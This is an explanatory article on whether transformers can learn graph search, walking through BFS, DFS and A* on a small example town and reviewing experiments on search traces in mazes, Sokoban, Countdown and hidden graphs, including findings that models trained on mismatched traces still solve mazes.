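# Can transformers learn graph search, and can they do it internally?

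## What are graph search, a search trace and internal search?

A graph is a set of nodes (points) and edges (links between pairs of nodes). In a directed graph, each edge runs only one way. A path is a chain of edges from one node to another, and graph search is the task of finding one, usually given only a list of edges, a start node and a goal node. Many problems have this form. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) lists telephone routing, mazes, circuit-board layout and theorem-proving by machine.

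Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, can approach such a task in two ways. A model can write out its search before it answers, using tokens, the word-like units that it reads and writes. A written record of a search algorithm's steps, including dead ends, is called a search trace. Alternatively, the model can answer immediately, so any searching happens in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute and pass on. This is called internal search, and it leaves no written record. The difference matters in practice because, as *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) points out, people can supervise a model by reading its written reasoning only if the model cannot do the same reasoning internally.

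### Three searches of one small town

An imaginary town has eight street corners on a square grid and eight one-way streets, each a block long. Six of the corners lie in a row from west to east: B, A, S, C, F and G, at coordinates (0,0) to (5,0). The other two, D and E, lie a block north of C and F, at (3,1) and (4,1). The start is S and the goal is G. From S, one street runs west to A and on to B, where it ends. Another runs east from S to C. From C, a traveler can go straight on to F, or north to D, east to E and south to F. The last street runs from F to G.

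A node is reachable from another if some path leads there. G is reachable from S, but not from A or B, because you can't drive the wrong way on a one-way street. Two paths lead from S to G. The shortest path is S–C–F–G, which has three edges. The other, S–C–D–E–F–G, has five.

Breadth-first search (BFS) works outward from the start in rings. It keeps a queue of nodes it has reached but not yet examined, examines the oldest, and adds any new neighbours to the back. Here it examines S, then A and C (one step away), then B, D and F (two steps), then E and G (three). It records where it first reached each node from, so once it gets to G it can trace the path back through F and C to S. BFS always finds a path with the fewest edges because it finishes each ring before starting the next, but in this town it examines all eight corners, including the dead end.

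Depth-first search (DFS) follows one branch as far as it goes and backs up only when it is stuck. If it takes streets in alphabetical order, it goes from S to A to B, finds no way on, backs up through A to S, and then visits C, D, E, F and G. This is the five-edge path; DFS does not guarantee the shortest one. DFS is useful for studying transformers because its progress forms a natural sequence (S, A, B, A, S, C, D, E, F, G) in which each entry is one move from the last. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses DFS in its proofs partly for this reason.

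A* (pronounced "A-star"), the algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced, uses a hint about where the goal lies. It gives every node n that it reaches a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost still to come. On a grid the usual choice is the Manhattan distance, the number of blocks east–west plus the number north–south:

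h(n) = |x_n − x_goal| + |y_n − y_goal|

The algorithm keeps an open list of nodes that it has reached but not yet dealt with, and a closed list of nodes that it has. At each step it moves the open node with the lowest f to the closed list and opens that node's neighbours, or lowers their scores if it has just found a cheaper way to them. It stops when it closes the goal. S begins on the open list with f = 0 + 3 = 3, and the run goes like this:

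| Step | Closes | Opens (g + h = f) | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 1 + 4 = 5; C: 1 + 2 = 3 | C, A |
| 2 | C | D: 2 + 3 = 5; F: 2 + 1 = 3 | F, A, D |
| 3 | F | G: 3 + 0 = 3 | G, A, D |
| 4 | G | nothing; the search ends | A, D |

A\* closes four nodes where BFS examined eight, and it never reaches B or E. The saving comes entirely from the heuristic. If h is zero everywhere, A\* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, as Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*. On streets of equal length, Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out in rings much as BFS does.

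A bad heuristic can do worse than waste time. A* is sure to return a cheapest path only if h never overestimates the remaining cost, a property that goes by the name of admissibility. The Manhattan distance passes, because no route along a grid can be shorter than the count of blocks. It also passes a stricter test, consistency: h never falls by more than the cost of the edge just travelled, so A* never has to reopen a node that it has closed. (Papers on transformers also use "heuristic" for something less welcome, a shortcut that lets a model guess the right answer without searching. Here "shortcut" will do for that.)

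### From a run of A* to a search trace

A search trace is a log of a run like the one in the table. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) logged A\* runs on mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They wrote a short line of tokens each time A\* opened or closed a node, and added the finished path at the end. They then trained transformers to generate the trace and path for a new puzzle. A model trained this way is a trace-trained model (they call it "search-augmented"). They compared these models with solution-only models, which learned from puzzles and finished paths without traces.

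Opedal and colleagues define a search trace as a sequence of steps that the algorithm could have taken in that order. Whether a model's written steps meet this definition is called trace validity. Suppose a model, given the town, writes that it closes S, then A, then C, F and G, and answers S–C–F–G. The answer is right, but the trace is invalid because A* would have closed C, which stood at 3 on the open list, before A, which stood at 5.

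### What one forward pass can do

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In graph experiments, the tokens are mostly node names. Ma and Sojoudi's prompts list each edge as its first node, its second node and a marker, and then give the goal node, a marker that means "begin", and the start node. In that format, the town takes 28 tokens.

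The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention adds information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, in amounts computed from the vectors themselves. For example, the vector of the token for the street from C to F can take in the information that another street leads from F to G. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's vector. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. To write more, the model appends that token to the sequence and runs again.

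Training adjusts the network's weights so that this prediction gives the true next token a higher probability. During training the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use it has only the ones it wrote itself, a mismatch that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) stress in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

The most important constraint for search is that a transformer has the same number of layers however hard the problem is. A longer list of streets means more arithmetic in each layer, but the layer does that arithmetic in parallel, so the number of successive stages doesn't grow. BFS needs more rounds in a bigger town, whereas an eight-layer transformer must either fit the search into its eight layers or spread it over many forward passes by writing tokens. A layer need not correspond to one step of BFS, though. Attention acts on every node at once, so one layer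 may do the work of several BFS steps, and how many is partly a question that can be settled by proof.

### Lookahead

The size of a graph is a poor guide to how much searching it demands. In a town of a thousand corners, a goal next door to the start is easy to find. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, therefore measure difficulty by lookahead. Their task is to name the next node on the way from a start to a goal in a directed graph without cycles. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, let the S_i be the paths from the start that share no other node with P, and count length in edges. Then the lookahead is

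L = min(|P|, max |S_i|)

There are two ways to find out which branch to take. One can follow the right branch until it reaches the goal, which takes |P| steps, or follow the wrong branches until they all end, which takes as many steps as the longest of them. The lookahead L is the smaller of these two numbers. In the town, the choice at S is between A and C. P is S–C–F–G, which has length 3. The only rival paths are S–A and S–A–B, so the longest has length 2, and L = min(3, 2) = 2. The detour through D and E is not a rival because it also begins with C.

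Lookahead also applies to deduction. In an example from Saparov and colleagues, Alice is a mammal. If she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded, and if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver. Also, if she is a mammal, she has fur, and if she has fur, she sheds. A reasoner asked to prove that Alice can shiver can make two inferences from "mammal", each of which begins a two-step chain, so the lookahead is again 2.

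In a star graph, several arms of equal length run out from the start without crossing, and one of them ends in the goal. The lookahead equals the length of the arms. With three arms of three edges each, P and its rivals all have length 3, so L = 3. Every arm looks the same near the centre, so a model cannot pick the right one by counting links or measuring lengths. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who built their experiments on this graph, point out that the task is easy if you start at the goal and work back, because each step then has only one option. This method is called backward chaining, and its ease made it more surprising that transformers failed the task under ordinary training.

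By the formula, a star graph with arms of two edges has lookahead 2, but a model can solve it by backward chaining with a single look-up. It finds the one edge that ends in the goal and answers with the node at the other end. Xu and colleagues leave such graphs out of their tests as needing no lookahead. Small lookahead values therefore deserve some suspicion, and values from different papers are not always comparable.

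### Three ways to set the test

In experiments with written search, the prompt gives the graph and the model writes a trace and then its answer. The model gets one forward pass for each token of the trace, and its attention can reach the steps it has already written. Lehnert and colleagues tested their trace-trained models this way, and Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Beyond Semantics* with 30 by 30 mazes.

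Other experiments allow a single forward pass, in which the model gets the graph, the start and the goal and must name the next node. Xu and colleagues ask only for the first node after the centre of a star graph, since the rest of the path is trivial once that choice is right. Letting a model write out the whole path, one node per token, does not remove the difficulty. At S it still has to write A or C, and unless it may write out dead ends and backtrack, it must work out which is right before it writes. Solution-only models in mazes face the same difficulty, because the many tokens they write include no dead ends.

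Both kinds of experiment use an in-context graph, one that the prompt lists in full. Researchers can also train a model on the edges of one fixed graph until it has memorised them, then prompt it with only a start and a goal. A graph learned this way is called an in-weights graph. A model working with an in-context graph can attend directly to every edge, but it gets a new graph each time. With an in-weights graph, the model has to recover the edges from its weights, but it may have had all of training to learn how they fit together. Results from one set-up may therefore not hold in the other.

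### Four questions in place of one

"Can transformers search?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

A transformer of a given size can represent search if some setting of its weights makes it search correctly. Without training a model, mathematicians can determine whether such weights exist, either by constructing them, as Ma and Sojoudi do for DFS, or by proving that none exist.

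The second question is whether training can find such weights. Training adjusts weights gradually and may never reach a solution even if one exists, especially when the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. Xu and colleagues argue that earlier experiments appeared to contradict one another because people did not separate this question from the first, which is whether such weights exist.

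The word "scaling" covers two possible failures on larger problems, which need different experiments. A model that has learned to search small graphs may fail on deeper ones. A new model trained on large graphs from the start may also never learn to search, even though a model of the same size succeeded on small ones.

If a model trained on search traces solves more mazes than one trained only on solutions, the traces helped, but the model may not reach its answer by carrying out the steps it writes. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which uses A* to prepare training traces for the number game Countdown, explicitly does not assume that the trained model runs A* internally. Checking whether traces are valid helps, but finding an invalid trace before a right answer, or a valid one before a wrong answer, does not establish what caused the answer. Tampering with the training traces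 is a more direct test. Valmeekam and colleagues trained some of their models on traces from other mazes. If a model trained that way still solves mazes, the search recorded in its training traces cannot be the reason.

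## Can a transformer learn to write out a search by training on search traces?

A transformer trained on search traces can learn to write out a search on mazes, well enough to reproduce runs of A\* that are thousands of tokens long without a single wrong token. The evidence comes from models that Lehnert and colleagues trained from scratch at Meta. Their vocabulary contained only tokens for describing puzzles, searches and solutions, so they never saw ordinary text.

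### The trace of a small maze

Each line of a maze trace has five tokens. The first is "create" if A\* is putting a node on the open list, or "close" if it is moving the node to the closed list. Two tokens give the node's coordinates, and two more give its costs g and h, where h is the Manhattan distance. The costs include the letter c so that the model can tell a cost of 2 from a coordinate of 2.

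Lehnert and colleagues illustrate the format with a maze of 3 by 3 cells, in which the start is at (0,2) and the goal at (1,0):

| Line of the trace | What A\* is doing |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Opens the start, three blocks from the goal |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Closes the start, the only open node |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Opens the one neighbour that isn't a wall |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Closes it in turn |
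| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Opens a neighbour with f = 2 + 1 = 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Opens another, also with f = 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie in favour of (0,0) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Reaches the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Closes the goal and stops |

Four shorter lines then list the path: (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0). The trace takes 45 tokens and the path 12.

Most tokens in the trace are easy to predict from the prompt and the earlier tokens. To write the line for (1,1), the model must check in the prompt that (1,1) is not a wall, add one to the cost of the node it came from, and count the blocks to the goal. Choosing which node to close is harder because the trace never lists the open nodes together. The model has to find every "create" line that has no matching "close" and pick the one with the lowest total. Still, no token in the trace depends on how the rest of the search will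 turn out, whereas nearly every token that a solution-only model writes does.

A\* could have broken the tie by closing (1,1), which also borders the goal, and returned a different path of the same length. For one dataset, the researchers fixed the rule for ties and the order of neighbours, so each maze had exactly one correct trace. For another, they randomised both, so a maze could have many correct traces and several optimal paths. Randomising doesn't make A\* less efficient, but a model trained on these traces will write varied traces for the same maze, which turned out to be useful.

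### Traces against solutions in mazes

Lehnert and colleagues made the mazes by turning 30–50% of the cells into walls at random, and kept only those whose shortest path was at least as long as the grid was wide. They trained models with 15, 46 and 175 million parameters (adjustable weights). Each model had one stack of layers to read the maze and another to write the output, with six, eight or nine layers in each stack.

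On the data with fixed ties, Lehnert and colleagues counted an output as correct only if it matched that of A\* token for token. The trace-trained models did so on more than 90% of test mazes. Solution-only models did worse, although their outputs were about a tenth as long, and even the smallest trace-trained model beat much larger solution-only ones. The gap was widest with 100,000 or fewer training examples, where solution-only accuracy fell sharply while trace-trained accuracy stayed high. Solution-only models caught up with the weakest trace-trained model only on large datasets. Overall, Lehnert and colleagues report that trace-trained models needed a tenth as much training data and could be five to ten times smaller.

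Exact match gives a solution-only model no credit for finding an equally short path that isn't the one A\* chose. The scoring rule for the randomised data avoids this problem by counting a maze as solved if any of 64 sampled outputs contains an optimal path. This rule is lenient, since a model whose samples succeed one time in twenty would pass about 96% of mazes if the samples were independent. It also ignores the trace. But it is equally lenient to both kinds of model, and the trace-trained ones kept their lead. Adding parameters did little for the solution-only models when data were scarce.

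As the mazes grew, solution-only accuracy dropped quickly, while trace-trained accuracy held up, even in the smallest model. Each model was tested on mazes generated with the same settings as its training mazes, so the results show that trace training keeps working on larger mazes. The experiment did not test whether a model trained on small mazes can solve big ones.

Lehnert and colleagues saw no sign that small mistakes accumulated over thousands of tokens. They attribute this to attention, which lets the model consult the whole earlier trace at every step.

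### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto docks. The worker can't pull, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Each node is now an arrangement of the worker and all the boxes, so the graph is far bigger than that of a maze of similar size. The researchers ran a randomised A\* on 7 by 7 boards with two boxes, two docks and two extra wall cells. The heuristic was the sum of the Manhattan distances from each box to its nearest dock. Some traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens. The researchers dropped every sequence longer than 10,000 tokens to fit their hardware, which removed the puzzles that needed the most searching.

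They tested on 200 new puzzles, again with 64 samples for each:

| Parameters | Model | Found a correct plan (%) | Found an optimal plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45M | Solution-only | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| 45M | Trace-trained | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| 45M | Trace-trained, after three rounds of shortening | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| 175M | Solution-only | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| 175M | Trace-trained | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| about 750M | Solution-only | 96.5 | 92.2 |

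The differences are much smaller than in the mazes, and four percentage points is only eight puzzles. The largest solution-only model is three puzzles behind the best small model on optimal plans, which is within the margins of error, and it found *some* correct plan more often than any other model. So the Sokoban result is better evidence that training on traces can make up for a model's smaller size (the 45M model has about a seventeenth as many parameters as the largest) than that a model needs traces. Finding an optimal plan for 87% of puzzles is rather good for a solution-only model, which writes out no search, even allowing for its 64 attempts.

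### Shortening the traces

The trace-trained models wrote traces about as long as those of A\*. To shorten them, Lehnert and colleagues took the 45M Sokoban model and sampled 32 outputs for every training puzzle. If the shortest output that ended in an optimal plan was shorter than the puzzle's existing trace, it replaced that trace in the training set. They then trained the model for 10,000 more steps on the revised set. They did this three times, each time sampling from the latest model, and named the resulting models Searchformer.

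After three rounds, the traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. The abstract describes this as 26.8% fewer search steps, but the measurement was in tokens. The average covers only samples that ended in an optimal plan, so it leaves out the puzzles that the model failed to solve optimally. The shorter traces don't make the model faster than A\*, because it needs a forward pass through its decoder for every token it writes about a node, while an ordinary program opens or closes the node with a little arithmetic. Searchformer also lacks the guarantee of an optimal plan that A\* has with an admissible heuristic. Even with 64 attempts, it failed to find an optimal plan for about 6% of the puzzles.

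The comparison also depends on which heuristic A\* uses. Summing each box's distance to its nearest dock can match two boxes to the same dock, which underestimates the work left. A more accurate heuristic would shorten A\*'s traces too.

A model trained on A\* could plausibly come to write shorter traces than A\* by learning from lucky runs. Among 32 runs with different choices, some will happen to go straight towards the goal, and a model trained on those runs can learn which choices tend to shorten the search. That would amount to a better heuristic. But the filter checked only the length and the final plan, so it would also have passed a sample that skipped a step A\* requires. The next section covers later work by other researchers on whether such traces are valid.

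Shorter traces were useful because, as Lehnert and colleagues warn, traces may grow exponentially longer as the optimal plan gets longer. Writing out the search makes each step easier but requires many more steps.

### Search as text: the Countdown experiments

A\* traces record an efficient algorithm, including its costs. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used messier traces from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Countdown is also a graph search problem, where each node is the set of numbers still available and each edge is an operation that replaces two of them with their result.

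Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, give an example in the same format. The task is to make 25 from 56, 58, 15 and 8, and the search, in condensed form, runs:

- 58 − 56 = 2, which leaves 15, 8 and 2
  - 8 × 2 = 16, which leaves 15 and 16
    - 15 + 16 = 31, wrong
    - 16 − 15 = 1, wrong, so back to 15, 8 and 2
  - 15 × 2 = 30, which leaves 8 and 30
    - 30 − 8 = 22, wrong
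    - 8 + 30 = 38, wrong, so back to 15, 8 and 2
  - 15 + 8 = 23, which leaves 2 and 23
    - 2 + 23 = 25, the target

Of all this, a solution-only model learns to write just three operations: 58 − 56, 15 + 8 and 2 + 23.

With four numbers there are 24 possible first operations (six pairs, four operations each), then 12, then 4, so there are at most 1,152 ways to play. A computer can try them all in an instant, but this model could handle only 4,096 tokens, too few to write them all down, so it had to search selectively. Gandhi and colleagues generated traces with twelve search strategies, all variants of BFS and DFS that used crude heuristics to discard unpromising branches. The traces include the current numbers, the moves, the backtracking and the checks against the target, but not the heuristic scores, so the model had to learn on its own which branches to skip.

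The strategies often failed: only about 57% of the 500,000 training traces reached the target. The solution-only model, by contrast, saw a correct solution to every problem. Yet on new problems the trace-trained model, with 250 million parameters, solved 51.27% and the solution-only model 25.73%. (The paper's "25%" improvement is in percentage points. The score doubled.)

Part of this gap may come from the number of attempts rather than from learning to search. A trace gives the model many chances to reach the target, while a solution-only model that writes one solution gets one. The maze experiments are a fairer comparison because solution-only models also got 64 attempts there, and they still fell behind.

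The trace-trained model did slightly worse than the average of the strategies it had learned from, but its task was harder because it had to do its own arithmetic. It made about two errors per trace. It did not simply copy one strategy, since even the closest match to the nodes it visited, a DFS variant, had an overlap score of only 0.57 out of 1.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, found a similar ceiling when they trained 54 transformers, with 3 to 48 layers, on Countdown traces. The best accuracies were around 53–54%, compared with 46–49% for the searches that produced the traces, under the same length limit. Doubling the width of the vectors in a 12-layer model, which quadruples its core parameters, changed the best score on one test set by less than a percentage point. A model trained on search traces seems to become about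 as good as the program it imitates, or a little better, and making it larger does not help much.

To get past that level, Gandhi and colleagues trained the model on its own output in two ways. Retraining it on its successful traces added about 5 points. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn a reward (here, for traces that were correct and short), added about 6. The fine-tuned models also solved about 36% of a set of problems that the strategies used to make the training data had failed to solve.

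That figure may include many problems that a different one of the twelve strategies would have solved. The models solved about 4% of the problems that none of the twelve could solve. Exhaustive search would solve any of these, so the strategies failed only because they discarded the wrong branches. Still, the models solved some of them, so they were not limited to copying the strategies.

### How much failure should a model see?

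Moon and colleagues thought clean solutions could still be useful in training, even if messy traces work better. A model trained on Countdown traces succeeded 73% of the time when they gave it the correct first step, and 92% of the time when they gave it the first two. But the resulting traces were unlike what the model would have written itself, so training on them risked damaging what it had already learned.

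So they took a failed trace, found a place where the model had tried a wrong branch, replaced that step with the right operation, cut everything after it and let the model continue. The resulting trace looks like a search that makes some mistakes before finding the right step. After three rounds of training on these edited traces, followed by reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones. The same reinforcement learning without the edited traces gave 65–66%. When they instead gave the model extra reward for reaching steps of the correct solution, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. A later version of the paper, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, gave the method its current name, Guided-ReST.

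The clearest test of whether training on failures helps comes from Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026). In *Search, Fail, Recover*, they hid a directed graph and showed the model only the edges leading out of its current node, so a move that looked fine could lead, several steps later, to a dead end or a forbidden node. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 300 examples. Trained only on correct paths, it reached the goal 3.8% of the time. This rose to 76.5% when training also included failed branches, each labelled with the node to return to. About 48% of its backtracks went to exactly the point where it had gone wrong.

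No model could do well on this task without backtracking, because the information needed to choose correctly isn't in the prompt. So the gap of 73 points measures whether a model has learned to back up, and should not be read as the value of failures in general. Where the whole problem is visible, the gains were smaller: from 65% to 82% on 4 by 4 Sudoku of mixed difficulty and, by the paper's results table, from 29% to 50% on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. (The abstract gives a smaller gain for Blocksworld, 13 points.)

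On Sudoku, tripling the training on failed branches made the model better at choosing where to return, but it usually solved fewer puzzles. Returning to the right place only helps if the model then tries something different.

In *ASTRO* (2025), Meta researchers also applied this kind of training to large language models, teaching them to reflect and backtrack in their written reasoning.

### What a model picks up from the history

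A trace records both the current state of a search and how the search got there, and that history can mislead a model. If two searches reach the same position with the same options left, one after ten steps and the other after a hundred, the decision to continue or back up should be the same. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, tested this with 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one assigns true or false to variables so that every three-part condition in a list holds. They trained small transformers on 5,000 traces from a solver, while an ordinary program worked out the consequences of each move and flagged contradictions. When they paired situations with identical states but different histories, the models chose the same action in only 71% of the pairs.

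To fix this, the researchers blocked attention from each step to all earlier steps, so that the model could use only the problem and the current state. This guaranteed that the choices agreed in every pair. Given only the problem and the current state, the ordinary models solved 4.8% of puzzles and the models with blocked attention solved 93.4%. This comparison somewhat favors blocked attention, because the ordinary models had trained with the history that was removed. With the full history, the ordinary models solved 16.5% and the models with blocked attention 28.9%, both poor results.

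Phua and colleagues trace the low score of the blocked models to the position of tokens in long sequences, and Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in Countdown. Some transformers number their tokens from the beginning of the sequence, while others use rotary encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are. Adding 16 to every position changed about a quarter of one numbered model's predictions about where to search next, but it changed none of a rotary model's predictions.

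The layout of the trace also matters. When Phua and colleagues trained models to visit every node of a tree, the models learned breadth-first traces reliably but failed on depth-first ones. In a breadth-first trace, the next node to visit is the next entry in a written queue. In a depth-first trace, the model has to check whether it has already visited all of a node's children, and the record of those visits is scattered through the text. When the researchers rewrote the traces to list the visited children at every step, depth-first search became as easy to learn as breadth-first. Scattering alone does not prevent learning, though, because the A\* traces scatter the open list in much the same way and the maze models still learned them.

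This fits with the Sudoku experiments, where the program that runs Beresnev and colleagues' model deletes the failed branch from the text after a backtrack. If it deletes everything, the model may make the same mistake again. Leaving a short note on what failed, and why, raised the solve rate. The state that Phua and colleagues showed their models also included the alternatives already tried. A model can do without most of the history, but it needs a record of what has already been tried.

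### Searching a tree the model cannot see

In the maze and Countdown experiments, the model generated every step itself. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) isolates the choice of where to look next. The model searches a hidden tree with rewards at a few of its endpoints. At each turn it names a node, and an outside program returns that node's children and a noisy estimate of how promising the node is.

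They proved that transformers can represent several standard strategies for this task exactly. Three layers are enough to pick the unvisited node whose parent has the best estimate. Twelve layers are enough for UCT, a rule that chooses a path down from the root by balancing promising branches against less explored ones. The proofs show that suitable weights exist for an idealised transformer, with simplified attention and vectors that get longer as the search does. They don't show that training will find those weights.

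Training did produce something close, in that eight-layer models trained on traces of these strategies matched the strategies on measures such as how often they found the best reward. The models also worked on trees and search lengths somewhat beyond those in training, though performance fell as the difference grew.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model in the hidden-graph experiments, to navigate from one academic paper to another. Its rate of finding the target rose from 0.262 to 0.500. When a UCT program instead chose where the original model looked next, the rate rose only to 0.286. The fine-tuned model also proposed and judged candidates itself, so much of its gain probably came from doing that better, although Kim and colleagues present the gain as an improvement in searching.

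The models trained from scratch did not always behave like the reference strategies whose scores they matched. Kim and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model and its reference strategy gave to each possible next node. These were close for strategies that choose directly among the unvisited nodes, but differed much more for strategies that walk down from the root, like UCT, despite the matching scores. Some of the difference is harmless because the order of certain visits does not matter. But the training traces also recorded only the node at the end of each walk, so the model had to work out the whole route before writing a single token.

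## Does a model trained on traces follow the search it writes?

On mazes like those it trained on, a trace-trained model mostly follows the rules of the search it writes, but it may not need to follow them to solve a maze. Valmeekam and colleagues checked traces line by line and found that most correct answers came after a valid trace. They also trained models on traces paired with the wrong mazes, and these models solved about as many mazes as models trained on the right traces, and sometimes far more.

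### Replaying a trace

Their models had about 380 million parameters and learned from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with A\* traces in Lehnert and colleagues' format. One model trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. Another trained on mazes with randomly scattered walls, which can contain loops and which Lehnert and colleagues also used. They then tested each model on 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds: these two, two more loop-free kinds called Kruskal and depth-first mazes (the latter have long corridors and few forks), and caves that a random walk digs out of solid wall.

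The checker is a program that reads a trace one line at a time and keeps its own open and closed lists. It stops at the first line that the lists or the maze don't allow. In the eight-corner town, for example, a trace that closed S and then F would fail, because closing S opens only A and C. For each error the checker looks for, the table shows the percentage of all 5,000 test mazes in which that error came first.

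| First error | Wilson model | Random-wall model |
|---|---|---|
| A line is not in the proper form | 35.8 | 31.1 |
| Closes a node that is not on the open list | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| The final path differs from the one the trace leads to | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Opens or closes a wall cell | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Ends without closing the goal | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Closes a node twice | under 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Opens a node that is not next to the last one closed | 0.0 | 0.1 |
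| No error | 42.6 | 39.7 |

Malformed lines probably rank first on the list because the Wilson model solved no caves or random-wall mazes. On unfamiliar mazes, the models often kept writing until they reached the length limit.

The checker has no error for closing the wrong open node, so it can count a trace as valid even if the trace doesn't always close the node with the lowest f. For example, it would pass the trace that closed A before C in the town.

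### Familiar mazes and longer ones

The Wilson model found a path in 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those paths came after a valid trace. It solved 54.0% of depth-first mazes, with valid traces for 92.0% of the solutions. Between 81.1% and 93.0% of the random-wall model's solutions had a valid trace, depending on the kind of maze. The researchers also found correct paths after invalid traces in Lehnert and colleagues' original models, at every size from 15 to 175 million parameters.

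An invalid trace was a strong sign that the answer would be wrong. The error counts and accuracy scores reported by Valmeekam and colleagues imply that when a trace failed the check, the Wilson model still found a path only about 3% of the time, and the random-wall model about 10%. Part of this link is automatic, since an output cut off at the length limit has neither a valid trace nor a path. Even so, these results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that there is a "pronounced lack of correlation" between valid traces and correct solutions.

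The link weakens on longer searches. For this test the researchers trained a separate model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A\* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and then tried it on shorter and longer ones:

| Length of the A\* trace (tokens) | Mazes solved (%) | Solutions with a valid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500, as in training | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
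| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

Accuracy fell more steeply than the extra chances for error in longer traces can explain. If every token carried the same small risk of a fatal error, accuracy in the longest group would have been closer to 50% than to the actual 16.2%. So the model had learned something that worked only at about the trace lengths it was trained on, whereas a program running A\* works the same way at its thousandth step as at its first.

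Trace lengths show a similar pattern. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model wrote longer traces where A\* needed longer ones (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02. The model solved five of 100 grids with no maze, which A\* solves by moving roughly straight to the goal. In many cases it wrote until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### Traces from the wrong maze

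To test whether the content of the traces mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled them among the training mazes. Each maze kept its correct path but received the trace of some other maze, with a different start and goal. Models trained this way wrote traces that looked like A\* but fitted a different maze, and not one of them passed the checker. Yet the models did well, as these percentages of mazes solved show:

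| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

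The 3.4-point gap on Wilson mazes could be noise, but the 33-point gaps in the bottom two rows are too large to be noise. The advantage of swapped traces for random-wall training also held in a repeat with different starting weights and in another with a different shuffle.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions further weakened the link between valid traces and correct answers. The Wilson model trained on correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6% accuracy on its own kind of maze and still wrote valid traces, while the one trained on swapped traces reached 99.5%. The random-wall model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Its most common error became closing nodes that were not on the open list. Across all five kinds of maze, it now found a path in about half of the cases where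 its trace was invalid, up from about a tenth.

### What the swapped traces establish

A trace from another maze does not show where the walls are in this one. If a model writes such a trace and then a correct path, it must have computed the path internally from the maze description, during the forward passes that produced the trace and the path.

A model trained on correct traces may still use them. The direct test would be to alter a trace that a model had already written and see whether its path changed, but the researchers tampered with traces only in training. Another of their experiments hints that the model does use correct traces. When they swapped some of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With all of them swapped, it recovered to match or beat the accuracy with none swapped. Valmeekam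 and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. A plausible reason for the dip is that a model can learn either to read the path off a reliable trace or to work it out without the trace, but a mixed training set teaches neither properly. If so, the model trained only on correct traces had been reading its paths off them.

The scoring also inflates some of the results. A path counts as correct if it moves through free cells and ends at the goal, whatever its length, whereas Lehnert and colleagues counted only optimal paths. This makes little difference in a loop-free maze because there is only one route. It may matter a lot in caves and random-wall mazes, where swapped traces did so much better. The model with correct traces may also have been a weak baseline there. It found a path of any length in just 56.2% of random-wall mazes, while Lehnert and colleagues' models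 reproduced A\* exactly in over 90% of theirs. The study also doesn't report a solution-only model trained on random-wall mazes, so it's unclear how much swapped traces added there.

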